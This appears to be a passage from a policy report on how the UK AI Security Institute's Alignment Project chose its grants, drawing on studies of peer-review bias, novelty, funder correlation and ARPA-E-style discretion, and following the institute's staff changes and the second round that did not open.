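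Li also had to work out how good the rejected applications were. NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, and many publish it even without the grant. She matched application titles to papers that came out too soon for a grant to have affected them, and counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

Li found that close reviewers were both better informed about applicants in their field and biased in their favour. Better information alone would lead reviewers to help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, while bias alone would lead them to help both. Each additional permanent member in an applicant's area raised her chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. The correlation between scores and outcomes was also more than 50% higher for applicants with at least one permanent member in their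 area. (These figures are from the draft and may differ from the published ones.) The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

Li's draft also includes a simple model of why a committee might listen to a reviewer it knows is biased. The committee wants to fund an application only if its expected quality is above U, the value of the best other use of the money. The reviewer gets an extra benefit, B, from any grant in his own area, so he recommends every application there with expected quality above U − B.

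Suppose, for illustration, that project quality runs from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely, that the alternative has a value U of 60, and that the reviewer sees quality exactly. With a bias of 10, he recommends every project above 50. These average 75, so the committee should follow his recommendations, even though a few of the projects are worse than the alternative. With a bias of 40, he recommends every project above 20. The average drops to 60, and the committee gains nothing by listening to him. If his bias is any larger, the committee should ignore him.

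A committee can tolerate a lot of bias in its advisers if it knows about the bias and can ignore their advice. That protection is weaker when the same funder sets the priorities and picks the grantees. If everyone involved in the selection shares the preferences of the people who wrote the agenda, nobody will discount the biased advice. AISI kept each applicant's Research Sponsor off the final panel, but about 700 applicants had already failed at the earlier stage, which the Sponsors reviewed.

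The 3% figure probably doesn't apply to AI alignment. A typical NIH committee has 15 to 30 permanent members, all of whom vote, so one member's enthusiasm has a limited effect, whereas one or two people may have decided the fate of a short application to AISI. Li also measured quality by citations, which is less convincing in a small field, where the people who choose the grants may also write many of the citing papers. But expertise may be worth more when very few outsiders can tell a new idea from one that failed two years ago. Individual enthusiasm and expertise probably both have larger effects in alignment than in medicine, and we can't tell from Li's results which effect would be greater.

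They also leave out people who never apply. Interviewed by Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li said that a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field or institution may put less effort into her research and her application. The NIH can tolerate this because it gets far more good applications than it can fund. The problem is more serious for AISI, because it wanted to attract people who had never worked on alignment and who can easily return to their previous work.

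### How experts score unusual ideas

Experts can also be too hard on their own field. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment at an American medical school that was giving out small grants for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers to rate the likely impact of 15 proposals each, chosen at random from 150, on a scale of 1 to 10. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

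The evaluators who knew most about a subject gave the lowest scores, about one point below those whose expertise was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more about a proposal, especially its faults. A heart specialist who reads a plan for a new thyroid test may notice mainly that it would help many patients, while a thyroid specialist may also notice reasons it might not work.

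This seems to contradict Li, who found that reviewers favoured their own area. But the NIH's reviewers knew who the applicants were and met to discuss the applications, while the medical school's evaluators worked alone and didn't know whose proposals they were reading. AISI's assessors also knew who the applicants were, so Li's study is the better guide to the Alignment Project. Still, AISI has some of the leading experts on the weaknesses of debate, and they might well mark down a proposal on debate for a flaw they would miss in one on economics.

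Boudreau and colleagues also measured how novel each proposal was. A librarian gave it keywords from the standard medical list, and the researchers counted the pairs of those keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. Scores rose with novelty at first, but the most novel fifth of proposals did much worse. This finding is less secure than the one about distance, because nobody can assign novelty at random and because it rests on 689 of the experiment's 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The reviewers may also have been right, since Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel research turns out worse on average.

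Novelty is hard to judge in a field as young as alignment. Using auction theory to supervise AI systems is a new idea to most alignment researchers, but to an economist it is a familiar method with a new application. One reviewer might therefore penalize a proposal for novelty when another would not. A funder that writes its own research questions can influence this, because reviewers who have been told that it wants economics are less likely to reject an economist's proposal as strange. But this only helps unusual ideas that the funder has already thought of.

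### An illustration: two funders and one shortlist

A good idea that one funder rejects can still get money from another that doesn't make the same mistake.

Suppose there are 100 good ideas and each of two funders misses 20% of them. If the funders judge independently, the chance that both miss a given idea is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so together they would miss about four of the 100. If they choose from a shared shortlist that leaves out 20 of the good ideas, both miss all 20, even if they disagree about everything on the list.

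Most real cases fall in between. If the correlation between the two funders' mistakes is r, the share of good ideas that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r.

| How the two funders work | Correlation (r) | Good ideas that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 4 out of 100 |
| With partly overlapping mistakes | 0.5 | 12 out of 100 |
| From one shared shortlist | 1 | 20 out of 100 |

By February 2026, the Alignment Project had 16 backers, including AISI. The others probably saw only the full proposals, in which case they could not consider the roughly 700 applicants rejected at the first stage. A rejected applicant who wanted a second opinion had to find a funder outside the coalition.

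Sharing a shortlist also has advantages. Applicants fill in one form instead of 16, and nobody has to find 16 sets of reviewers. Independent funders would also accept more bad ideas. If two of them each wrongly accept 10% of bad ideas, together they will accept 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much is lost by missing a good idea compared with wasting a grant. The extra failures are probably worth paying for if one unusual approach to alignment might matter enormously and most failures cost a few hundred thousand pounds.

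Independence is hard to keep in practice. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored research projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. Panel members who see one another's scores too early may therefore adopt each other's doubts more than each other's enthusiasm.

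The small size of the field makes this worse. Two funders looking for an expert on AI control will probably call the same few people. AISI also published its agenda partly to persuade other funders to support the same work. If it succeeds, more money will go to its questions, but the other funders will be less likely to fund whatever AISI has missed. Having a separate panel choose the grantees might not help much if its members came from the same small community, and a second funder with different tastes would probably help more.

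### How far researchers will bend

In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers studied competitions in which the NIH set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. He found that winners published more than losers, and that their papers were closer to the aims of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years.

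Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. He looked at who entered each competition and how similar their earlier work was to its topic. When scientists pass up a large sum because the topic is a little too far from their own, their choice gives some indication of how much money they would need to switch. By his estimate, a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change her research by 30%, more than the NIH awards in any of its common grants.

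*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted funding.

One objection to combining the two jobs is that applicants will change their plans to suit the funder. If Myers is right, most won't change them much, and many will return to their old subject within a few years. This should reassure anyone who fears that AISI will divert a whole discipline, but it is less encouraging for AISI, which wants people to stay in the field.

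The $4 million figure can't apply directly to the Alignment Project. Its largest grants were £1 million, or about $1.3 million, and more than 800 people applied anyway. One reason is that the first form was short, so applying took little effort. Many of the applicants were also probably theorists, who can change topic without buying new equipment or retraining a laboratory's staff. AISI had also described its problems in each discipline's own terms. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists who won a grant for work on rules for AI systems, are still doing mechanism design, and applying their usual methods to AI is a much smaller change than becoming AI researchers.

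Some applicants may have changed only the description of their work. A learning theorist who already planned to study how neural networks forget could call the forgotten material "safety constraints" and apply under AISI's question on that subject. If she would have done the same work anyway, the grant has changed only its title. This trick works best on a funder that checks proposals against its own wording. Specialists in the field should be harder to fool, which is an argument for having the people who wrote the question review the proposals.

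The length of a grant also affects how much risk researchers will take. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would change their plans. Longer grants increased the willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. People may behave differently with real money, but these survey answers suggest that the four to six months AISI recommended for projects it funded directly would attract mostly cautious research, however bold the people choosing the projects were. They also suggest that a longer grant alone wouldn't persuade a young researcher on a temporary contract, who needs results before it ends, to try an idea that will probably fail.

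### One director who writes the programme and picks the teams

Some American agencies deliberately both set priorities and pick grantees. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which dates from 1958 and supported early work on the internet. DARPA hires scientists and engineers for a few years and lets them decide which proposals to fund. They can ask for outside opinions but don't have to follow them. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies the key elements of this model as a flexible organisation and directors with the authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively.

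The US government copied the model for energy research when it created ARPA-E. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that Congress gave the agency's programme directors "significant discretion" in recommending projects, so they don't have to follow reviewers' scores. Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), created by a 2022 law. An ARIA programme director publishes a thesis about what a field is missing, invites comments on it, and then opens a call and leads the choice of teams. ARIA has backed the Alignment Project and has its own programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, Safeguarded AI.

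ARPA-E is the most useful of the three for judging the model because it collects outside reviews and then lets its directors overrule them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the agency's internal records to compare the directors' choices with those the reviewers would have made.

Each programme starts with a director and a technical target. In 2010, for example, one director wanted a car battery that cost about $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage, when lithium-ion batteries typically cost $800 to $1,200. Researchers submit short concept papers, and the agency encourages some to write full proposals. About three outside experts score each full proposal for its impact, technical merit, team and management. Applicants can reply to the reviews before the programme director recommends which proposals to fund. The head of the agency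 nearly always agrees with the director's recommendations.

Goldstein and Kearney looked at 165 completed ARPA-E projects. If the agency had funded only the proposals with the highest average scores, 55% of those projects would have been rejected. If its directors had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been close to 69%, the overall rejection rate. The directors were therefore closer to ignoring the scores than to following them.

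When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about. A proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 had a better chance than one with three 3s. Directors seemed to want at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and did not seem to mind if another reviewer hated the proposal. They also preferred proposals that a reviewer had called "creative", even after Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the scores.

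AISI required proposals to pass every criterion, which gave more weight to a proposal's weakest point than to its strongest.

Directors also thought about how the projects fitted together. The battery programme funded new materials for lithium batteries, new ways to manufacture them and designs that used no lithium. An outside reviewer who reads a handful of proposals can't easily choose such a mixture, because she doesn't know what else the agency is considering. This is good evidence that having one body set priorities and pick grantees produces a more coherent portfolio, but weaker evidence that a coherent portfolio gets better results.

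The projects that reviewers had rated poorly did about as well as the others, judged by papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest such as private investment. Two of the 15 comparisons were exceptions. Projects with at least one harsh score were about 14 percentage points less likely to have led to a patent application, and 11 points less likely to have produced any of the three results. Chance alone could explain that many exceptions.

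The numbers are also too small to show that the two groups were equal. Projects with low average scores were about five points less likely to produce a paper, but the margin of error runs from roughly 20 points less likely to nine points more. Nobody knows what would have happened to the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E rejected, either. They might have done better than anything it funded. And five or six years is too short to tell whether a battery has changed the energy industry. (Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E has funded, as the paper discloses.)

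Still, Goldstein and Kearney's results suggest that overruling reviewers doesn't have to lead to bad choices. Reviewers' scores aren't a very reliable standard anyway. Of the three studies of NIH grants that Goldstein and Kearney cite, one found that scores predicted some of the variation in later papers and citations, another found that they did so only for the very best-scoring grants, and a third found no link at one of the NIH's institutes.

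The ARPA-E model would be difficult to copy for the whole Alignment Project. The director of the battery programme could know enough about batteries to choose between 74 proposals, but nobody knows enough about cryptography, psychology and reinforcement learning to choose between the 800 applications AISI received. AISI would have needed a director for each discipline, or a much narrower call.

A laboratory with no connection to ARPA-E can test whether a battery the agency funded meets its target, so a poor director's failures will eventually show. There is no equivalent test for whether a theorem has made future AI systems safer. A poor director of alignment research could fund ten years of papers that cite one another, and it might take a long time for anyone to be sure they were useless.

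### Which safeguards would work for AISI?

ARPA-E's directors serve three-year terms. They can renew, but they can't expect a long career there, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices. A fixed term also limits the damage from one person's bad idea, since the next director can drop it. AISI is only three years old, so it hasn't had much time to become attached to old programmes. But its chief scientist helped invent debate, and a successor with no stake in the method might find it easier to stop funding debate if it fails.

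Fixed terms have a drawback in AI. A director who will need a new job in three years may not want to offend potential employers. Because the field has only a few large employers, they are likely to include the companies and research groups that her grants affect.

When an ARPA-E director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director takes over the review and manages the project if it wins. This works if the agency has a second person who understands the subject and doesn't know the applicants. Such a person is probably harder to find in AI control than in energy research.

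The applicants' right to reply would be easier to copy. Reviewers sometimes misunderstand a proposal, especially when a cryptographer is writing for alignment researchers, or the other way round. A one-page reply would let the applicant correct them before the decision. It would suit the 101 shortlisted proposals better than the 800 short forms, which AISI hoped to get through in a week.

ARPA-E also holds an open competition every three years for any idea that fits its mission, which helps it find what its directors miss. Jennifer Gerbi, one of the agency's leaders, said in an interview reported by Executive Gov that the open competitions reveal "areas that we had no idea existed". AISI also invited ideas from outside its list, but those applicants competed with people answering the institute's own questions. A separate fund with different reviewers would give them a better chance. A tenth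 of the £27 million would pay for six projects at £450,000 each.

These safeguards don't have to slow a funder down. AISI's systemic safety grants used more than 150 outside reviewers, who had about a week to complete their reviews. The Alignment Project, which AISI ran itself, took almost seven months from launch to the announcement of the winners. That was probably partly because the announcement was timed for a summit, but AISI's record still offers little evidence that keeping selection in-house saves much time.

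### Who decides whether it worked?

A funder that chose both the questions and the grantees will find it hard to admit that either choice was wrong. AISI's Sponsors check each month on the progress of projects they helped to shape. They are good judges of whether a team has done what it promised, but because they recommended the project, they are less well placed to say whether the promised work was worth £450,000.

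One answer is to let someone else do the evaluation. Congress required an outside assessment of ARPA-E, and the National Academies carried it out. Goldstein and Kearney's study began as part of that work, which is how they got access to confidential scores. In Britain, a body such as the National Audit Office, which examines whether departments get value for money, could do something similar for AISI. It would need AISI to keep good records, including the scores of rejected proposals, because without them an evaluator could only describe the projects that were funded.

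AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to request the names of its selection panel members, although officials can refuse on several grounds. Parliament left ARIA outside the Act, which gives it more freedom to take risks without explaining each one but leaves people who suspect it of favouring friends with fewer ways to find out.

Using the research it funds also helps AISI check its quality. If AISI pays for a better test of whether models hide their abilities, its own staff will try to use the test and will soon notice if it doesn't work. This is probably the best argument for combining the two jobs, though it is much stronger for practical research on safeguards, control and testing than for a proof about debate that nobody expects to use for years.

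### Criticism of AISI's grants, and its replies

Critics have questioned the Challenge Fund's payment terms, the debate method and the Alignment Project's money from AI companies. AISI changed the payment terms, and a respondent on AISI's side accepted some of the doubts about debate. The assurance that the companies' money had not influenced the selection came from OpenAI.

The complaint about payment had the clearest result, perhaps because AISI could see that small charities would be unable to take part. Someone who thinks the questions are wrong is easier to ignore, because she probably won't apply and AISI can fill the programme without her.

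## Can an institute keep funding the priorities it has set?

Some of the problems on AISI's list could occupy mathematicians for a decade. Less than a year after AISI published the list, its chief scientist and several of his colleagues announced they were starting a new organisation. AISI had promised a second round of grants for summer 2026, but the round had not opened by August.

### Short grants for long problems

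AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The shorter range was not a strict limit.

UK AISI didn't explain why its own projects should be so short. One possible reason is that the government's financial year ends on 31 March, and departments often can't carry unspent money into the next one. AISI said winners would hear by 19 November 2025 and typically start within two weeks of signing the agreement. A four-month project that began in early December would have finished at about the end of the financial year, but a six-month project would have overrun it.

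At the August 2025 webinar, a questioner pointed out that this left no time to hire anyone. A university can easily take three months to recruit a researcher, which is half of a six-month grant. AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their timetables, and that it would consider a later start, such as March 2026. The money could also pay PhD students for work on the project, but not for a full four-year PhD, so a professor who wanted to train a new alignment researcher would have needed another funder for most of the degree.

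The other terms also suited settled researchers with short projects. The funding agreement would end if the lead researcher moved to another university, which is a particular risk for younger academics on temporary contracts. Monthly payments tied to milestones could be awkward for a mathematician who spends three months on a proof that fails, because AISI would need someone able to judge whether she was making progress.

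A team could ask AISI for more money, but AISI did not guarantee it. Suppose a problem takes six years and each grant lasts two. The team would need two renewals, and if each had an even chance, the team would have a one in four chance of being funded to the end. The Alignment Team's habit of dividing problems into smaller pieces helps, because a piece may be worth publishing even if nobody funds the next one. But a professor with a secure career in another subject might still want better odds before switching.

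### The second round

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it wrote that applications for the next round would "open this summer". By August, according to the Alignment Project's website, AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

A good deal had changed at AISI in between:

| 2026 | Event |
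|---|---|
| February | AISI announces the 60 grants and promises another round |
| June | Geoffrey Irving and colleagues announce a new non-profit organisation |
| July | The Prime Minister announces the break-up of DSIT, AISI's department |
| August | AISI has a new director, and its website says a similar programme is unlikely that year |

AISI does not seem to have said which of these events, if any, affected the second round. The departures may have had no effect on it. The break-up of DSIT could have caused practical problems, since applicants had used that department's online portal. AISI may also have wanted to see how the first 60 projects went before paying for more.

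AISI had twice raised hopes of another funding round that did not arrive as expected. In 2024 it planned to follow its small systemic safety grants with larger ones, but it does not seem to have done so. Applicants who spent the spring of 2026 revising rejected proposals may have had nowhere to submit them.

With the Alignment Project closed, none of AISI's three schemes was taking applications. AISI expected to offer further academic grants but had not given their subject, size or date. But it should be able to start a small scheme fairly quickly, because by mid-2025 it had cut the Challenge Fund's target time between first application and decision from as many as 30 weeks to about ten.

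There is also no sign that AISI was short of money overall. In June 2026, its *About* page listed "long-term resourcing commitments". The extra £120 million that the government promised in October could pay for grants too, but AISI also has to test models, and it can postpone a grant round much more easily than a test of a model that a company is about to release.

### Why the chief scientist left

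The new organisation launched as Sequent, and its founders later renamed it Resolution. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that it brought together researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group. Timaeus specialises in singular learning theory, the geometric approach to training that AISI had included in its call for proposals.

Irving leads the organisation's research. Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also came from AISI, and Resolution expected more of the Alignment Team to join them. Its main office is in Berkeley, California, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

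Irving gave family reasons for leaving. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called AISI his favourite job to date and said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the move was better for his partner. He planned to keep advising AISI and encouraged experienced research directors to apply for his old job.

The founders set up a large new organisation so that researchers could try many approaches to alignment at once while staying in close contact. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years, and they don't know of any approach that is likely to work on its own. Separate groups that share ideas only every six months would have six exchanges in three years.

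Resolution compared its plan with work at AI companies and small non-profits, and did not criticise AISI. But its argument also applies to the Alignment Project, which spread its money over 60 projects in eight countries. Researchers in Toulouse and at Stanford could each solve half of a problem without either team noticing. However, teams that work apart are less likely to make the same mistake, and Resolution accepts that universities are the best place for some alignment research.

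AISI does not seem to have named a new chief scientist or said who now leads its alignment research. It still had an Alignment Team in August, according to the project's website. An AISI job advertisement from early 2026 describes a separate new team on the risks of AI agents, with Benjamin Hilton as hiring manager and Irving as adviser. Finding a successor may take a while. Irving said AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers.

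The people who managed AISI's priorities were changing too. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported Beaumont's return to the intelligence agency GCHQ and the appointment of Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up AISI. Brigit Goebelbecker, AISI's strategy principal, was due to become chief executive of another organisation, CAIF, in October. CAIF credited her with "a central role in developing AISI's priorities".

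### What depends on the people who wrote the questions

When a civil servant leaves, the grant agreement continues, but some of the knowledge that makes the grant useful may be lost. A new Research Sponsor can read the proposal and the monthly reports, but may not know that her predecessor had talked the team out of a tempting experiment, or why.

Some turnover is normal. If each Sponsor has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, about 22 of the 60 projects would lose their original Sponsor if they all lasted two years, compared with about six if they all lasted six months. AISI could cope if the departures were spread out, because the remaining Sponsors could each take over a few projects. Coping would be much harder if several specialists in one subject left together, because the colleagues who would normally take over their projects would be gone too.

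It is unclear how many Sponsors AISI lost. Irving's departure may have affected the grants less than one would expect from his title, because by the end he was spending only about a fifth of his advisory time on alignment and the rest across most of AISI's research teams. Losing the researchers who worked on alignment every day could matter more.

Monitoring also requires judgement. Suppose a theorist promises to prove that a version of debate works, and after a year she proves that it can't. A manager who compared the result with the agreed milestones might record a failure, but the person who wrote the question might be delighted, because AISI could stop spending money on that version.

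Expertise matters most once the results arrive. A theorem about stable arguments, for instance, is useful to AISI only if someone there can fit it into a safety case and explain to ministers what has changed. If the people best able to do that are now in Berkeley, Resolution may make more use of the theorem than AISI does. The field would still benefit, since Resolution plans to publish openly by default. But part of the case for paying for this research from AISI's budget was that it would help AISI advise the government.

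Irving's advisory role should help with all of this. It also creates a possible conflict of interest, because he now runs a non-profit that might want a grant from AISI and competes with it for staff. AISI could ask him what a question meant or how to interpret a result, but leave him out of funding decisions.

### Should AISI keep the same priorities?

A new team might be right to drop some of the old questions. When AISI began its research on AI control, no company had put control measures in place, so researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that monitor their AI agents, according to Irving. AISI may now learn more by testing those systems than by paying for another simulated defence.

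Irving has also changed his approach. He told 80,000 Hours that AISI's Alignment Team had bet on field building, whereas Resolution would rely more on AI systems to do the research. Resolution's founders point out that AI models have recently made progress on open problems in mathematics. If models can prove many of the smaller results, AISI might get more from £450,000 of computing power than from a mathematician's salary.

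It is far from certain that an institute can keep funding the priorities it has set. Resolution's founders admit that today's models are worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving, and that some of the models' mistakes will be very hard to catch. Researchers have to learn that judgement somewhere. Resolution does not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring, and it worries that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer people to train them. AISI's grants to universities could fill this gap in training.

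### What coalition money can do

The Alignment Project's outside funders make it less dependent on AISI's budget. Each grant agreement is between the host organisation and the funder or funders paying for it, so a university whose grant comes from a charity should be safe from a cut in government spending. The funders can also support longer projects, and CIFAR, for example, may extend its four Canadian grants for a second year.

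Funders could pay for new projects without running another competition. Reviewers have already read the 41 full proposals that AISI turned down, and some were presumably good. A funder with £2 million could support four of them at £450,000 each, though it would have to check that the teams were still available and the ideas still new.

The coalition relied on AISI to write most of the questions, run the competition and provide expert support. The sixteen backers could replace one another's money much more easily than they could replace AISI's alignment specialists. If AISI no longer wanted to run the scheme, another member would have to take over. UK Research and Innovation and CIFAR both know how to organise a grant competition, but they would need to find people who could judge a proposal on debate.

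Resolution may become another source of grants. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes its award from the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The guaranteed part, $108 million, is about three times the total the Alignment Project had raised by February 2026. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. A private donor can move that fast partly because it doesn't have to hold an open competition, but without one, nobody else could apply for the money.

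Most of the grant will pay for Resolution's own research, but it includes a small budget for outside projects, so an applicant whom AISI rejected might get a second chance. The second review would not be fully independent, because some people at Resolution helped write AISI's questions and may overlook the same good ideas. Resolution's own priorities also depend on Coefficient Giving continuing to fund it, since it has no other funder so far.

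### The first results

AISI does not seem to have published any results from the 60 projects, but it is too early to conclude much from this. A six-month project that began in March 2026 would have ended in September, and a two-year project would continue until 2028. Mathematicians and economists often wait months or years more for a journal to publish their work.

The closest thing to an early result is Bergemann and Morris's working paper with Koh, though the grant may not have funded it. AISI accepts code, experiments and prototypes as well as papers.

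Every team has to give AISI a final report on its findings and any financial and impact assessments AISI requires. In its answers to applicants, AISI did not promise to publish these reports. Publishing at least a summary of each would help a new Sponsor or another funder continue the work, especially if the summary included failed approaches, which researchers seldom write up for journals.
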